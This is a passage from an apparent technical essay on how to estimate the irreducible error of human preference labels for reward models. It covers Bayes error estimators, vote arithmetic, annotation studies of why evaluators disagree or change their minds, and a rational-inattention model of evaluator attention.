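A good embedding helps by making d and L smaller. Halving (k/n)^(1/d) takes four times as many items in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten, and text embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and real texts may vary along far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

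More data doesn't reduce δ, which reflects what the embedding leaves out. For example, two answers to a sum that differ in one digit may have almost the same embedding, so a comparison with the right answer first looks nearly identical to one with the right answer second. Evaluators agree with each other on each comparison, but the two labels are opposite, and a nearest-neighbour estimate would treat this as disagreement.

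Discarding information can never lower the true Bayes error, so Renggli and colleagues try many embeddings and keep the lowest estimate. That works well as long as every estimate is too high, but in a small sample the lowest one may be low only by chance. For preference data, a reward model's own internal representation would be an obvious embedding to try. However, it would lack any information the model didn't capture, so the estimate could count the model's avoidable mistakes as unavoidable.

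### Why no estimator has a general guarantee

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 comparisons at random from a population of a million and collects one label for each. If everyone agrees on every comparison, and the favourite is equally likely to come first or second, the Bayes error is 0. If people split evenly on every comparison, it is 50%. The developer sees 1,000 labels without any pattern in both cases unless the same comparison comes up twice, and there is about a 61% chance that no comparison does.

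A larger sample would eventually separate these two worlds, but there are always harder cases. Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (1999) that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of items and labels for which the estimator's expected error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Their construction resembles the two worlds above, with soft labels of 0, ½ and 1.

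Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) conclude in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* that nobody can claim a universally superior estimator, no matter how many simulations they run. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a similar result for classifiers, whose error can approach the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly, so waiting for a classifier's error to level off doesn't solve the problem.

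Guarantees are possible if similar items have similar soft labels. For the related problem of estimating the lowest possible squared error, Devroye and colleagues prove that under this smoothness condition, the estimate's expected error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in up to four dimensions, where n is the number of items. In ten dimensions, their bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many items. A developer can't check from single labels whether preferences are smooth in this sense, and the one-digit example suggests that sometimes they are not.

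Repeated labels avoid the problem in the two-worlds example. With two labels on each of just 100 comparisons, the developer would see the two labels always agree in one world and disagree about half the time in the other.

### Tests against known answers

Since theory can't show which estimator is best, researchers test them on data where they know something about the Bayes error. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) compared seven estimators on three image and three text datasets. Its test, which Ushio and colleagues later adopted, adds known amounts of label noise. A perfect estimator scores 0 and random guessing scores 1. For lower bounds, the best score was 0.02 on handwritten digits but 0.29 on SST2, a set of short texts.

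On Yelp reviews, a nearest-neighbour estimator got a perfect score of 0.00 even though its estimates clearly failed to follow the added noise. The best known classifier was wrong on 27.8% of these reviews, so the range of possible Bayes errors was too wide for the failure to affect the score. The same could easily happen with preference data.

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) ran a stricter test on simulated data in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*. They arranged two classes in four ways, from a pair of simple clusters to nested spheres, and ran 2,500 simulations for each scenario. They considered an estimator usable if 95% of its errors fell within a range less than five percentage points wide. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall and needed about 1,000 items per class to reach this target. With four features, 1,000 per class was still enough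 for three of the arrangements, but the nested spheres needed 2,500. With 12 or more features, excluding a method suited only to the simple clusters, the most accurate estimator missed the target in every arrangement.

Their results also show that density estimators can fail badly. With ten features and 2,500 items per class in interleaved clusters, the standard version was typically off by 28 points. A new version, which leaves each item out of its own density estimate and makes other changes, was off by about five points. The best way to turn a nearest-neighbour error into an estimate also changed with the number of features. The upper bound was closest to the truth with few features and the lower bound was often closest with many, so a developer would have to know which case applies. However, every simulated feature helped to separate the classes, so estimation might be easier for an embedding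 with many redundant dimensions than its size suggests.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built simulated worlds where the decisions are more realistic but the Bayes error can still be calculated exactly. In one of them, a conference accepts or rejects papers based on eight factors, such as novelty and technical validity, plus a random adjustment that no predictor sees. The Bayes error is 3.4% for a predictor that sees all eight factors, 9.1% for one that doesn't see novelty, and 10.9% for one that sees neither novelty nor validity.

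Nearest-neighbour estimators often overestimated the Bayes error in this world and in a similar one about companies defaulting on debt. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true value, especially when all the factors were visible. The estimates improved only slowly as the sample grew. Removing eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper, lowered the estimates but didn't make them accurate. The task was also easier than it would be with preference data, because the estimators used a table of relevant attributes rather than embeddings of text. A developer who relied on such an estimate could stop improving a reward model too early, believing the remaining errors were unavoidable.

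### What three or five votes can show

Repeated labels remove the need to find similar comparisons, but the direct estimator underestimates the Bayes error when each comparison has few votes. With three votes per comparison, no formula can correct this in general, because very different populations can produce exactly the same distribution of votes.

Write u for η(1 − η). Three votes split two to one with probability 3u, so the share of split votes in a dataset gives the average of u. If the outputs appear in random order, the votes contain no further information about how evenly people divide. The following populations all have the same average:

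| Population | Bayes error | Three votes: share that split 2–1 | Five votes: share that split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison splits about 79/21 | 21% | 50% | 28% |
| All splits from 0/100 to 100/0 are equally common | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| One third are unanimous, two thirds split evenly | 33% | 50% | 42% |

A developer with three votes on each of a million comparisons could not tell these populations apart, but one with five votes on each could. Five votes split three to two with probability 10u², so the frequency of such splits also gives the average of u². If the middle row is correct, five votes on enough comparisons narrow the possible range of the Bayes error from 21–33% to 23–28%.

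Dai and colleagues found that accurate predictions of vote shares can hide this gap. In their simulated debt defaults, they used repeated labels to predict the distribution of vote shares. With two labels per case, the predicted distribution was only 0.017 away from the correct distribution of vote shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.144 away from the distribution of the true probabilities, which the Bayes error depends on.

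Estimating Bayes error as a single figure from a few votes per comparison requires an assumption about which splits of opinion are plausible in the population. Empirical Bayes methods use the whole dataset to estimate how common clear and divided comparisons are, then use that to interpret each set of votes. For example, if all splits are equally common, a 3–0 vote should contribute about 19% to the estimated Bayes error instead of zero, because many such votes come from comparisons on which people disagree. If most comparisons are clear, it should contribute much less. With three votes per comparison, the estimate depends heavily on how common each split is, which the votes only partly reveal.

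### How the estimates vary on real labels

Inoshita compared estimators on GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments with an average of 3.41 emotion labels each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the direct estimator put the lowest possible error at 25.8%, an empirical Bayes method put it at 37.9%, and NSB, a method designed for estimating entropy from small samples, put it at 39.1%. Nobody knows the true value, but the estimates differ by 13 points, which is enough to change what a developer would do next.

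The next step was to compare these limits with the error of an actual classifier. This requires care because, if the same votes determine both the limit and the classifier's score, chance variation in those votes affects both. For example, if annotators overall are evenly split on an item and three of them vote, a predictor that names the majority of those three votes will on average disagree with a quarter of them, but with half of any new votes.

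Inoshita therefore randomly divided each comment's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the limit and the other's to score the classifier. When the number of annotators was odd, the extra one went to the first group, so a comment with three labels had two for the limit and one for the score. This left only about 2.3 labels per comment for estimating the limit. Even with the split, the classifier may not be independent of these labels, because it may have learned the same annotators' habits from its training data.

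Splitting the votes can also reverse the direct estimator's bias. Suppose 70% of the population prefers one response in a comparison, and the comparison has five votes. Taking the smaller share of all five gives 25% on average. Using three votes to pick the favourite and the other two to measure how often people reject it gives 39% on average, because three votes sometimes pick the wrong favourite. The true contribution is 30%, so a developer who calculates both gets a range with one end too low on average and the other too high.

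On GoEmotions, the classifier was wrong on 38.8% of the labels set aside for scoring. Inoshita divided each estimate of the Bayes error by this error rate to get the share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid, which ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. If the lowest estimate is right, better models could remove about 62% of the errors. At the highest estimate, the classifier does slightly better than the supposed limit, which Inoshita treats as a warning sign rather than as superhuman performance.

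Leaked test labels can produce a much more extreme result. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers for their debt-default task, and the program it wrote scored 100%, although no predictor using only the visible information could have an expected accuracy above 97.5%. Under the true probabilities, the program's expected accuracy was only 96.1%.

Inoshita accepted a claim about GoEmotions only if it held for the lowest estimate of the limit, at the cautious end of the confidence interval, and with both seven and four classes. The only claim that met all these conditions was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

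The 33% is a very cautious figure. The lowest estimate comes from removing apparently careless labels and then applying the direct estimator, which already gives results that are too low. In a simulation with as few labels as GoEmotions has, this procedure overestimated annotators' carelessness (37.5%, against a true 21.2%) and underestimated the limit on error (21.6%, against a true 37.3%). Separating carelessness from real ambiguity took about 15 labels per item. Careless labels also belong in the Bayes error of the labels as collected, since no model can predict them. The 33% is therefore credible as a minimum, but another third of the error, or all the rest, may also be unavoidable.

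Estimates between the extremes may be more accurate than this suggests. In another of Inoshita's simulations, with three labels per item and a true limit of 26.1%, the direct estimator was 7.2 percentage points too low on average and NSB was 6.4 points too high. The true limit lay between the two estimates in all 100 simulated datasets, and the empirical Bayes method was off by only 0.1 points on average. But the simulated items came from the same family of distributions that the empirical Bayes method assumes, which favoured it.

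### What carries over to preference data

Of the datasets Inoshita used, the closest to preference labels is one in which five people judged whether each text was offensive. With two possible answers, the estimates of the lowest possible error ran from 17.3% to 21.2%, a spread of about four points, compared with 13 on GoEmotions. For irony, which also had two answers but slightly fewer labels, the spread was between five and six points. Both spreads are similar to the five-point range calculated above for five votes, so a developer with five votes per comparison can probably expect about this much uncertainty.

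If the limit is around 20%, five votes per comparison are enough to show that a reward model with an error of 33% has a lot of room to improve, but not enough to show that a model with an error of 22% has none. Three votes leave a wider range of possible limits. With a single label per comparison, the estimate depends on how well an embedding captures what evaluators respond to.

The arithmetic of votes and the reason for splitting annotators apply to any two-way choice, but the percentages from emotions, irony and offensive language don't carry over to preference labels. Those annotators judged one text at a time, whereas a preference label depends on the difference between two responses, which may be long and nearly identical. Similar comparisons are also harder to find when every prompt asks for something different. The Bayes error can also change as AI systems improve. If both responses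 in a typical comparison get better and the gaps between them shrink, people will split more evenly, and an estimate from older outputs will be too low.

A developer could settle the question for one source of preference labels by collecting many votes on a random sample of its comparisons, for example 50 votes on each of 1,000. The developer would need to use the same evaluators, instructions and interface as for the ordinary labels, show the outputs in random order, record who gave each vote, and keep every vote, including the outliers. With 50 votes, the direct estimator is clearly too low only for comparisons close to an even split. The developer could get a second estimate, which doesn't err on the low side, by identifying the favourite from 49 votes and checking it against the remaining one. This estimate would average about 41.5% for a comparison that splits 60/40, and exactly 50%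 for an even split.

The developer could also use such a dataset to find out which methods to trust when there are fewer labels. They could draw three or five of the 50 votes at random, apply each estimator to them, and see which comes closest to the estimate from all 50. They could test single-label methods against the same estimate, using a large set of ordinary comparisons from the same source. The sample would take 50,000 judgments, less than half of the 120,000 or more used for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset.

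## What annotation studies show about the causes of disagreement

Fifty votes on each comparison would show how much evaluators disagree, but not why. Some disagreements come from errors that evaluators would correct if they noticed what they had missed. Others come from stable differences between people, or from one person choosing differently on different days. Annotation studies have examined each of these causes, but rarely all of them in the same data.

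### How often people split over chatbot responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to real users' requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who either called a tie or chose a response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored the responses separately from 1 to 5. The study treated the difference between the two scores as a preference. It used the complete HelpSteer2 annotations because the public version leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

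Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

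The 39% is the share of pairs that diverge, not the Bayes error. One dissenter among four annotators is enough to make a pair diverge, so a comparison that splits the population 90/10 will diverge 34% of the time, or 27% with three annotators. If we ignore ties and the exclusion of slight preferences, a 39% rate with four annotators is consistent with a Bayes error anywhere from about 12% (if every comparison splits 88/12) to 22% (if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split). The gap between the two datasets may partly reflect differences in how many people judged each pair and how they recorded their views.

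### What the disputed pairs have in common

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they often disagreed about which categories applied. Their agreement on the exact set of causes for a pair, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62.

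| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
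| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by annotators. Many of their examples support this. In one, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could prefer the shorter one without having overlooked anything.

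Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table covers false statements and other faults in the responses. Zhang and colleagues say these can be hard to detect or can matter more to some annotators than to others. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer that response. Disagreement of this kind may therefore come from some annotators seeing a fault that others missed. The percentages don't measure how often that happened, and they leave out faults that every annotator missed, because those faults couldn't cause disagreement.

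The categories also describe how the responses differ, which may not be why the annotators disagreed. Pairs on which everyone agrees often differ in length too, so the 38% would be more informative alongside the same figure for those pairs. An annotator who preferred the shorter answer might consistently prefer brevity or might have been in a hurry that day.

An earlier study asked annotators for their reasons. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, sorted the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, by how many of eight strong reward models agreed with them. None of the eight models agreed with about 7% of the labels. Three new annotators then judged 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses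 were good or both were bad.

The causes depended heavily on which labels the researchers looked at:

| Cause | All eight models and most new annotators reject the original label | New annotators disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 2% |
| Different thresholds for "good enough" | 6% | 37% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 28% |
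| Harmful, false or irrelevant content in both responses | 18% | 4% |

Obvious errors were common when a single label disagreed with nearly everyone else's, but rare when careful people were divided. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, although the samples are small and the researchers assigned the causes themselves. Dropping comparisons on which people disagree would therefore remove many honest differences of opinion but very few of the errors that Yeh and colleagues found. "Mislabelling" here means a mistake that later annotators could see, so the 2% excludes mistakes that were just as hard for them to notice.

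### Reward models that stay decisive

A reward model that had learned where people disagree would give the two responses in a disputed pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't do this. On MultiPref, Skywork-Reward, a large public model, gave the higher-scored response an average 84% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed on a preference, and 76% when most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts scores directly put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

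Some of the models' apparent confidence on disputed pairs comes from the measure, which is the probability a model assigns to whichever response it scores higher and so can't fall below 50%. Majority voting is another likely cause, since it gives a three-to-one vote the same training label as a four-to-nil vote. Training on every individual label lowered the models' confidence. On MultiPref, the average probability fell from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed and from 66% to 58% where most had called a tie. But confidence fell on both kinds of pair, and Zhang and colleagues report that the models still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones.

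Models that predict a distribution of scores for each response raised the AUC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. This suggests that disagreement depends partly on the text, because if it came only from carelessness spread evenly over all pairs, nothing in the text could predict where it would occur. The result doesn't separate stable differences between annotators from changes of mind, since both are likely to be more common when two responses are close.

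Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness on a smaller scale. They asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, and compared the answers with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. However, the annotators were guessing what other people would choose, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in their guesses.

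### When the same person answers twice

Few preference datasets include repeat questions for the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, and found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

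The PluriHarms figure probably overstates inconsistency. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and by PluriHarms's analysis, four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one, both prompts ask for a story about children abusing a cat, but the second asks for much more graphic detail, so scores 15 points apart may be reasonable. In the three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

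PRISM also had 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

- 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, where they could see no basis for a preference, such as a reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100;
- 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54;
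- 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts, including a response that only repeated the user's words and still scored 47 on one occasion;
- 1 (2%) as a real but unsettled view.

These are shares of inconsistent pairs, not of all labels. The researchers chose the 44 pairs because their scores differed, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. The 25 non-attitudes make up under 4% of the 683 similar pairs in PRISM, and the classification doesn't cover the other 92 inconsistent pairs. The categories also depend largely on content. The researchers classified all 18 pairs with greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. But someone who scores "You're welcome!" at 50 may be thinking of the advice that came before it, and the matching didn't require the rest of the conversation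 to be the same.

Inconsistent annotators can change the result of a vote. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdict depends on which annotators a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so the natural comparison is the percentage of verdicts that flip under random removal.

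Deliberate repeats are easier to interpret. In the study of chatbot memory described earlier, people who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response 68% of the time. Not all of the remaining 32% are reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counts as a change. With only 75 repeats from ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Strong preferences were repeated more often than slight ones (74% versus 59%), but that gap could be due to chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nevertheless treated the slight preferences as too unreliable and tested its models only on the strong ones.

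In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session included 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, so each person answered each repeated comparison six to ten times.

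On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same one, and less consistent when the facts were more divided between the patients. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time, which happens to match the result of the memory study. The 6% to 20% estimates are probably a little low, because with only six to ten answers, the more frequent answer can seem more common than it is.

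The instability also varied a lot between people. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by how consistent their answers were and by how much a model of their choices changed between sessions. Personal reward models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

Some of this change may be worth following. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that no one can tell which from the choices alone, and that a developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that came from participants working out what mattered to them.

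Other judgments can be far more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Two different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. The disagreement here seems to come mostly from consistent differences in how people see similarity. But rating similarity is a different task from choosing the better response, and a one-point tolerance hides small changes.

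### Why a reproducible average doesn't make single labels predictable

Dataset makers sometimes report a different kind of consistency, which can seem to contradict these findings. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Annotators compared versions of the same answer with the advertisement at the front, early in the text, late in the text or at the end. The paper split the 258 conversations randomly into halves, estimated each position's popularity in each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates. After a standard correction for using only half the data, this split-half reliability was 0.975 for overall preference when the advertisement was labelled "sponsored" and 0.966 when it wasn't.

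Yet the best model tested predicted individual answers correctly only 50.5% of the time with the label and 55.8% without it. These figures cover six questions about each pair, including overall preference, each with three possible answers (version A, version B or a tie).

The two results are compatible because averaging reduces the variation that makes single labels hard to predict. Suppose people prefer late placement to early placement 60% of the time in every conversation. If 1,000 labels are split randomly into two halves, the share favoring late placement will usually be within about four points of 60% in both, so almost any split will show late placement ahead. But the best possible predictor of a single label will still be wrong 40% of the time, however many labels are collected.

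Split-half reliability therefore measures whether another batch of labels would produce the same average, which matters a great deal for choosing where to put advertisements. Ai and colleagues warn that split-half reliability isn't a ceiling on human performance. Their data can't be used to estimate that ceiling either, because the 18,576 judgments include exactly one for each combination of comparison, question and labelling condition. The model's errors could come from disagreement between people, from people's own inconsistency or from the model's limitations.

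### Separating differences between people from changes within a person

Asking several people the same question twice can separate stable differences from changes of mind, as explained earlier. Here is an invented result for 100 people and one comparison:

| First answer | Second answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 62 |
| A | B | 12 |
| B | A | 12 |
| B | B | 14 |

A gets 74% of the votes in each round, so two different people disagree 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 38%, of the time. One person disagrees with their own earlier answer 24% of the time. If everyone had the same underlying tendency to choose A, these two rates would be equal. The extra 14 points come from stable differences between people, which account for a bit over a third of the disagreement, and the rest comes from people being inconsistent in their own answers.

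The same table shows how much identifying the person choosing could improve a reward model's predictions. A model that always predicts A correctly predicts 74% of second answers, while one that predicts each person will repeat their first answer gets 76% right. Stable differences between people are a substantial part of the disagreement, but a single earlier answer is too unreliable a guide to a person's tendency to improve predictions much, and more answers from each person would help more.

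With many comparisons per person, researchers can divide the stable part further into general habits, such as preferring longer answers, and lasting reactions to particular comparisons. A reward model that learns only each person's general habits will miss these reactions, which may be important. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label texts, found that variation came largely from individual differences on certain items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

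In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) built a general statistical framework that separates the effects of an item's difficulty, an annotator's reading of that item, the annotator's general tendencies across items, and temporary influences such as tiredness. They note that these effects are hard to tell apart without repeated judgments, and that few datasets have enough structure for the full analysis.

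*VariErr NLI* (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All 500 items were sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each annotator explained their labels. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them. After annotators rejected some of their own labels, an average of 1.50 different labels per item remained. Keeping only labels that the other annotators accepted reduced the average to 1.28. Some of the original variation was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, but much of it remained after review. The further drop after peer review is harder to interpret, because the other annotators may have caught real mistakes or outvoted a defensible reading.

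Chew and colleagues' results depended on how they defined an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, nearly all the measurable variation was between annotators. The typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and the estimated rates one standard deviation below and above that were 2% and 21%. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit stable individual readings better than a single shared truth.

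That conclusion rests on only four annotators, and an annotator who rejects few of their own labels may be a lenient reviewer rather than a consistent labeller. The four did differ greatly in how strictly they judged other people's labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), however, gives some independent support for lasting differences. It found that one of the four chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41.

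Combining separate studies cannot fill the gap for preference labels. MultiPref's 39% diverging rate implies that two of its annotators disagree roughly 21% or 22% of the time, again ignoring ties and the exclusion of slight preferences. People in the memory study failed to repeat their own preference 32% of the time. Subtracting this repeat failure rate from MultiPref's disagreement rate would give a negative amount of stable difference, which is impossible when the same people label the same comparisons. The two studies differ too much in their tasks, response pairs and treatment of ties for the subtraction to be valid. Participants in the memory study also judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories, so the repeats don't measure how much different people would disagree.

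The evidence so far suggests that plain mistakes explain a minority of the visible disagreement about chatbot responses, and that people changing their minds explains a large part of the rest. We don't know how large, because none of these preference datasets has both several people per comparison and planned repeats, where the same person judges the same comparison again. Adding repeats for a few hundred comparisons would cost little compared with the original labels.

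Even a perfect version of this design would miss a mistake that nearly everyone makes every time. In the backup example, 96 people choose the script that saves an empty file and four choose the one that works. If they all answer the same way a month later, two people picked at random will still disagree about 8% of the time. The analysis will correctly attribute all of that disagreement to a stable difference in taste, since the four like detailed output. If an error is defined as a departure from the consensus, the four people who chose the working script will be counted as wrong. Asking the other 96 to review their labels won't help unless someone opens the file, and if the labels are split in half, both halves will show the same preference for the empty backup.

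## Whether labels alone can reveal that evaluators missed something

A developer usually has votes on many pairs of outputs. If evaluators had missed something, their votes on different pairs might contradict each other, and the developer could look for these contradictions without examining the outputs. Xing studies how much this check can reveal. Some kinds of inattention leave contradictions, but others leave votes that show no sign of a problem.

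### Attention as a multiplier

Xing's starting point is a theory that economists call rational inattention. Finding out which of two outputs is better takes effort, and people make the effort only while it seems worth the cost. They therefore pick up some differences easily and miss others. If p is the probability that an evaluator chooses A over B, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = default + attention multiplier × real difference

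The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. The real difference is how much better A is than B under the intended target. The attention multiplier is a number, zero or higher, that sets how strongly that difference affects the choice in this comparison. The default covers whatever pushes people towards one output regardless of its value, such as its position on the screen or a tidy layout. With no default and a multiplier of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

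In the theory, the multiplier is 1 divided by the difficulty of getting information, so making an answer twice as difficult to check halves the effect of its quality on the vote. Xing derives the formula only under special conditions and otherwise uses it as an approximation. The multiplier therefore combines effort, skill and interface design.

Under this model, two outputs that are close in value, like the tax explanations described earlier, can get the same vote as two with a large but hidden difference, like the medical answers. Suppose the tax explanations differ by 0.1 with a multiplier of 1, and the medical answers differ by 5 with a multiplier of 0.02. Without a default, the log-odds are 0.1 in both cases and the vote splits about 52/48, even though choosing the wrong medical answer could hurt someone and the choice of tax explanation hardly matters.

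### Why more votes don't separate value from attention

A vote share gives one number per comparison, and the model has three unknowns. A 70/30 vote has log-odds of about 0.85, which fits all of the following:

| Default | Attention multiplier | Real difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.85 | 0 | anything |
| 1.85 | 1 | −1 |

A thousand more votes would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. Xing proves that this holds for whole datasets. For any output values and attention multipliers, some set of defaults fits every vote share exactly. A larger reward model has the same problem, because the votes depend only on the product of attention and value, plus the default.

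If we assume there are no defaults, a majority always favours the better output, so the votes show which of two compared outputs is better but not by how much. This assumption fails for the backup scripts. Nobody opens the saved file, so the multiplier on the difference that matters is zero, and the tidy messages create a default of about 3.2, which is enough to produce a 96/4 vote.

Developers can remove one kind of default, favoring the output shown first, by showing each pair in both orders. If the first position adds 0.3 to an output's log-odds, it helps A in half the votes and B in the other half, and averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the effect. An output with a tidy layout keeps it in either position, so swapping positions doesn't cancel the layout's effect.

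Xing also separates how unpredictable a label is from how much information it carries about value. With a multiplier of zero and no default, each label is a fair coin flip, so it is as unpredictable as possible but carries no information about which output is better. For small multipliers, the information per label grows with the square of the multiplier. Suppose A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1. One label then carries about 0.16 bits about which is better if the multiplier is 1, and about 0.002 bits if it is 0.1.

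Under Xing's bound, a developer in this example needs at least 4 labels to name the better output with at most a 5% chance of error if the multiplier is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1. Those figures assume that the developer already knows the multiplier and that there is no default. Carefully choosing which pairs to label doesn't remove the need for many more labels at a low multiplier unless evaluators notice more in the chosen pairs. This goes against a common rule of thumb that near-even comparisons are the most informative to label again.

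### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking from votes that are individually right. In Xing's example, three outputs A, B and C have real values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. We can imagine them as contract summaries. B and C have the same layout, so people quickly spot the clause that C leaves out. A has a different layout, so comparing it with either of the others takes careful reading.

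| Comparison | Real difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60/40 for A |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60/40 for A |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88/12 for B |

The better summary wins a majority of the votes on every pair. But if developers collect equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A 53% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time.

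The Borda count is again the reason. A wins 60% of its votes, while B wins 64% because it beats C so visibly. If the developer had never compared B with C, the same votes on A versus B and A versus C would have put A first.

### A test for whether one score fits

The votes in this example do contain a warning. If each output has a single score, the log-odds for A over B are r(A) − r(B), and likewise for the other pairs. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives

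(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

In the example the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no set of scores can reproduce the votes. Xing proves that scores matching all the log-odds exist if and only if the sum is zero around every loop. This test is stricter than looking for majorities that go in circles. Here the majorities are consistently ordered, but A's lead over C is far too small. Scores that fit the other two votes would require A to beat C about 92/8.

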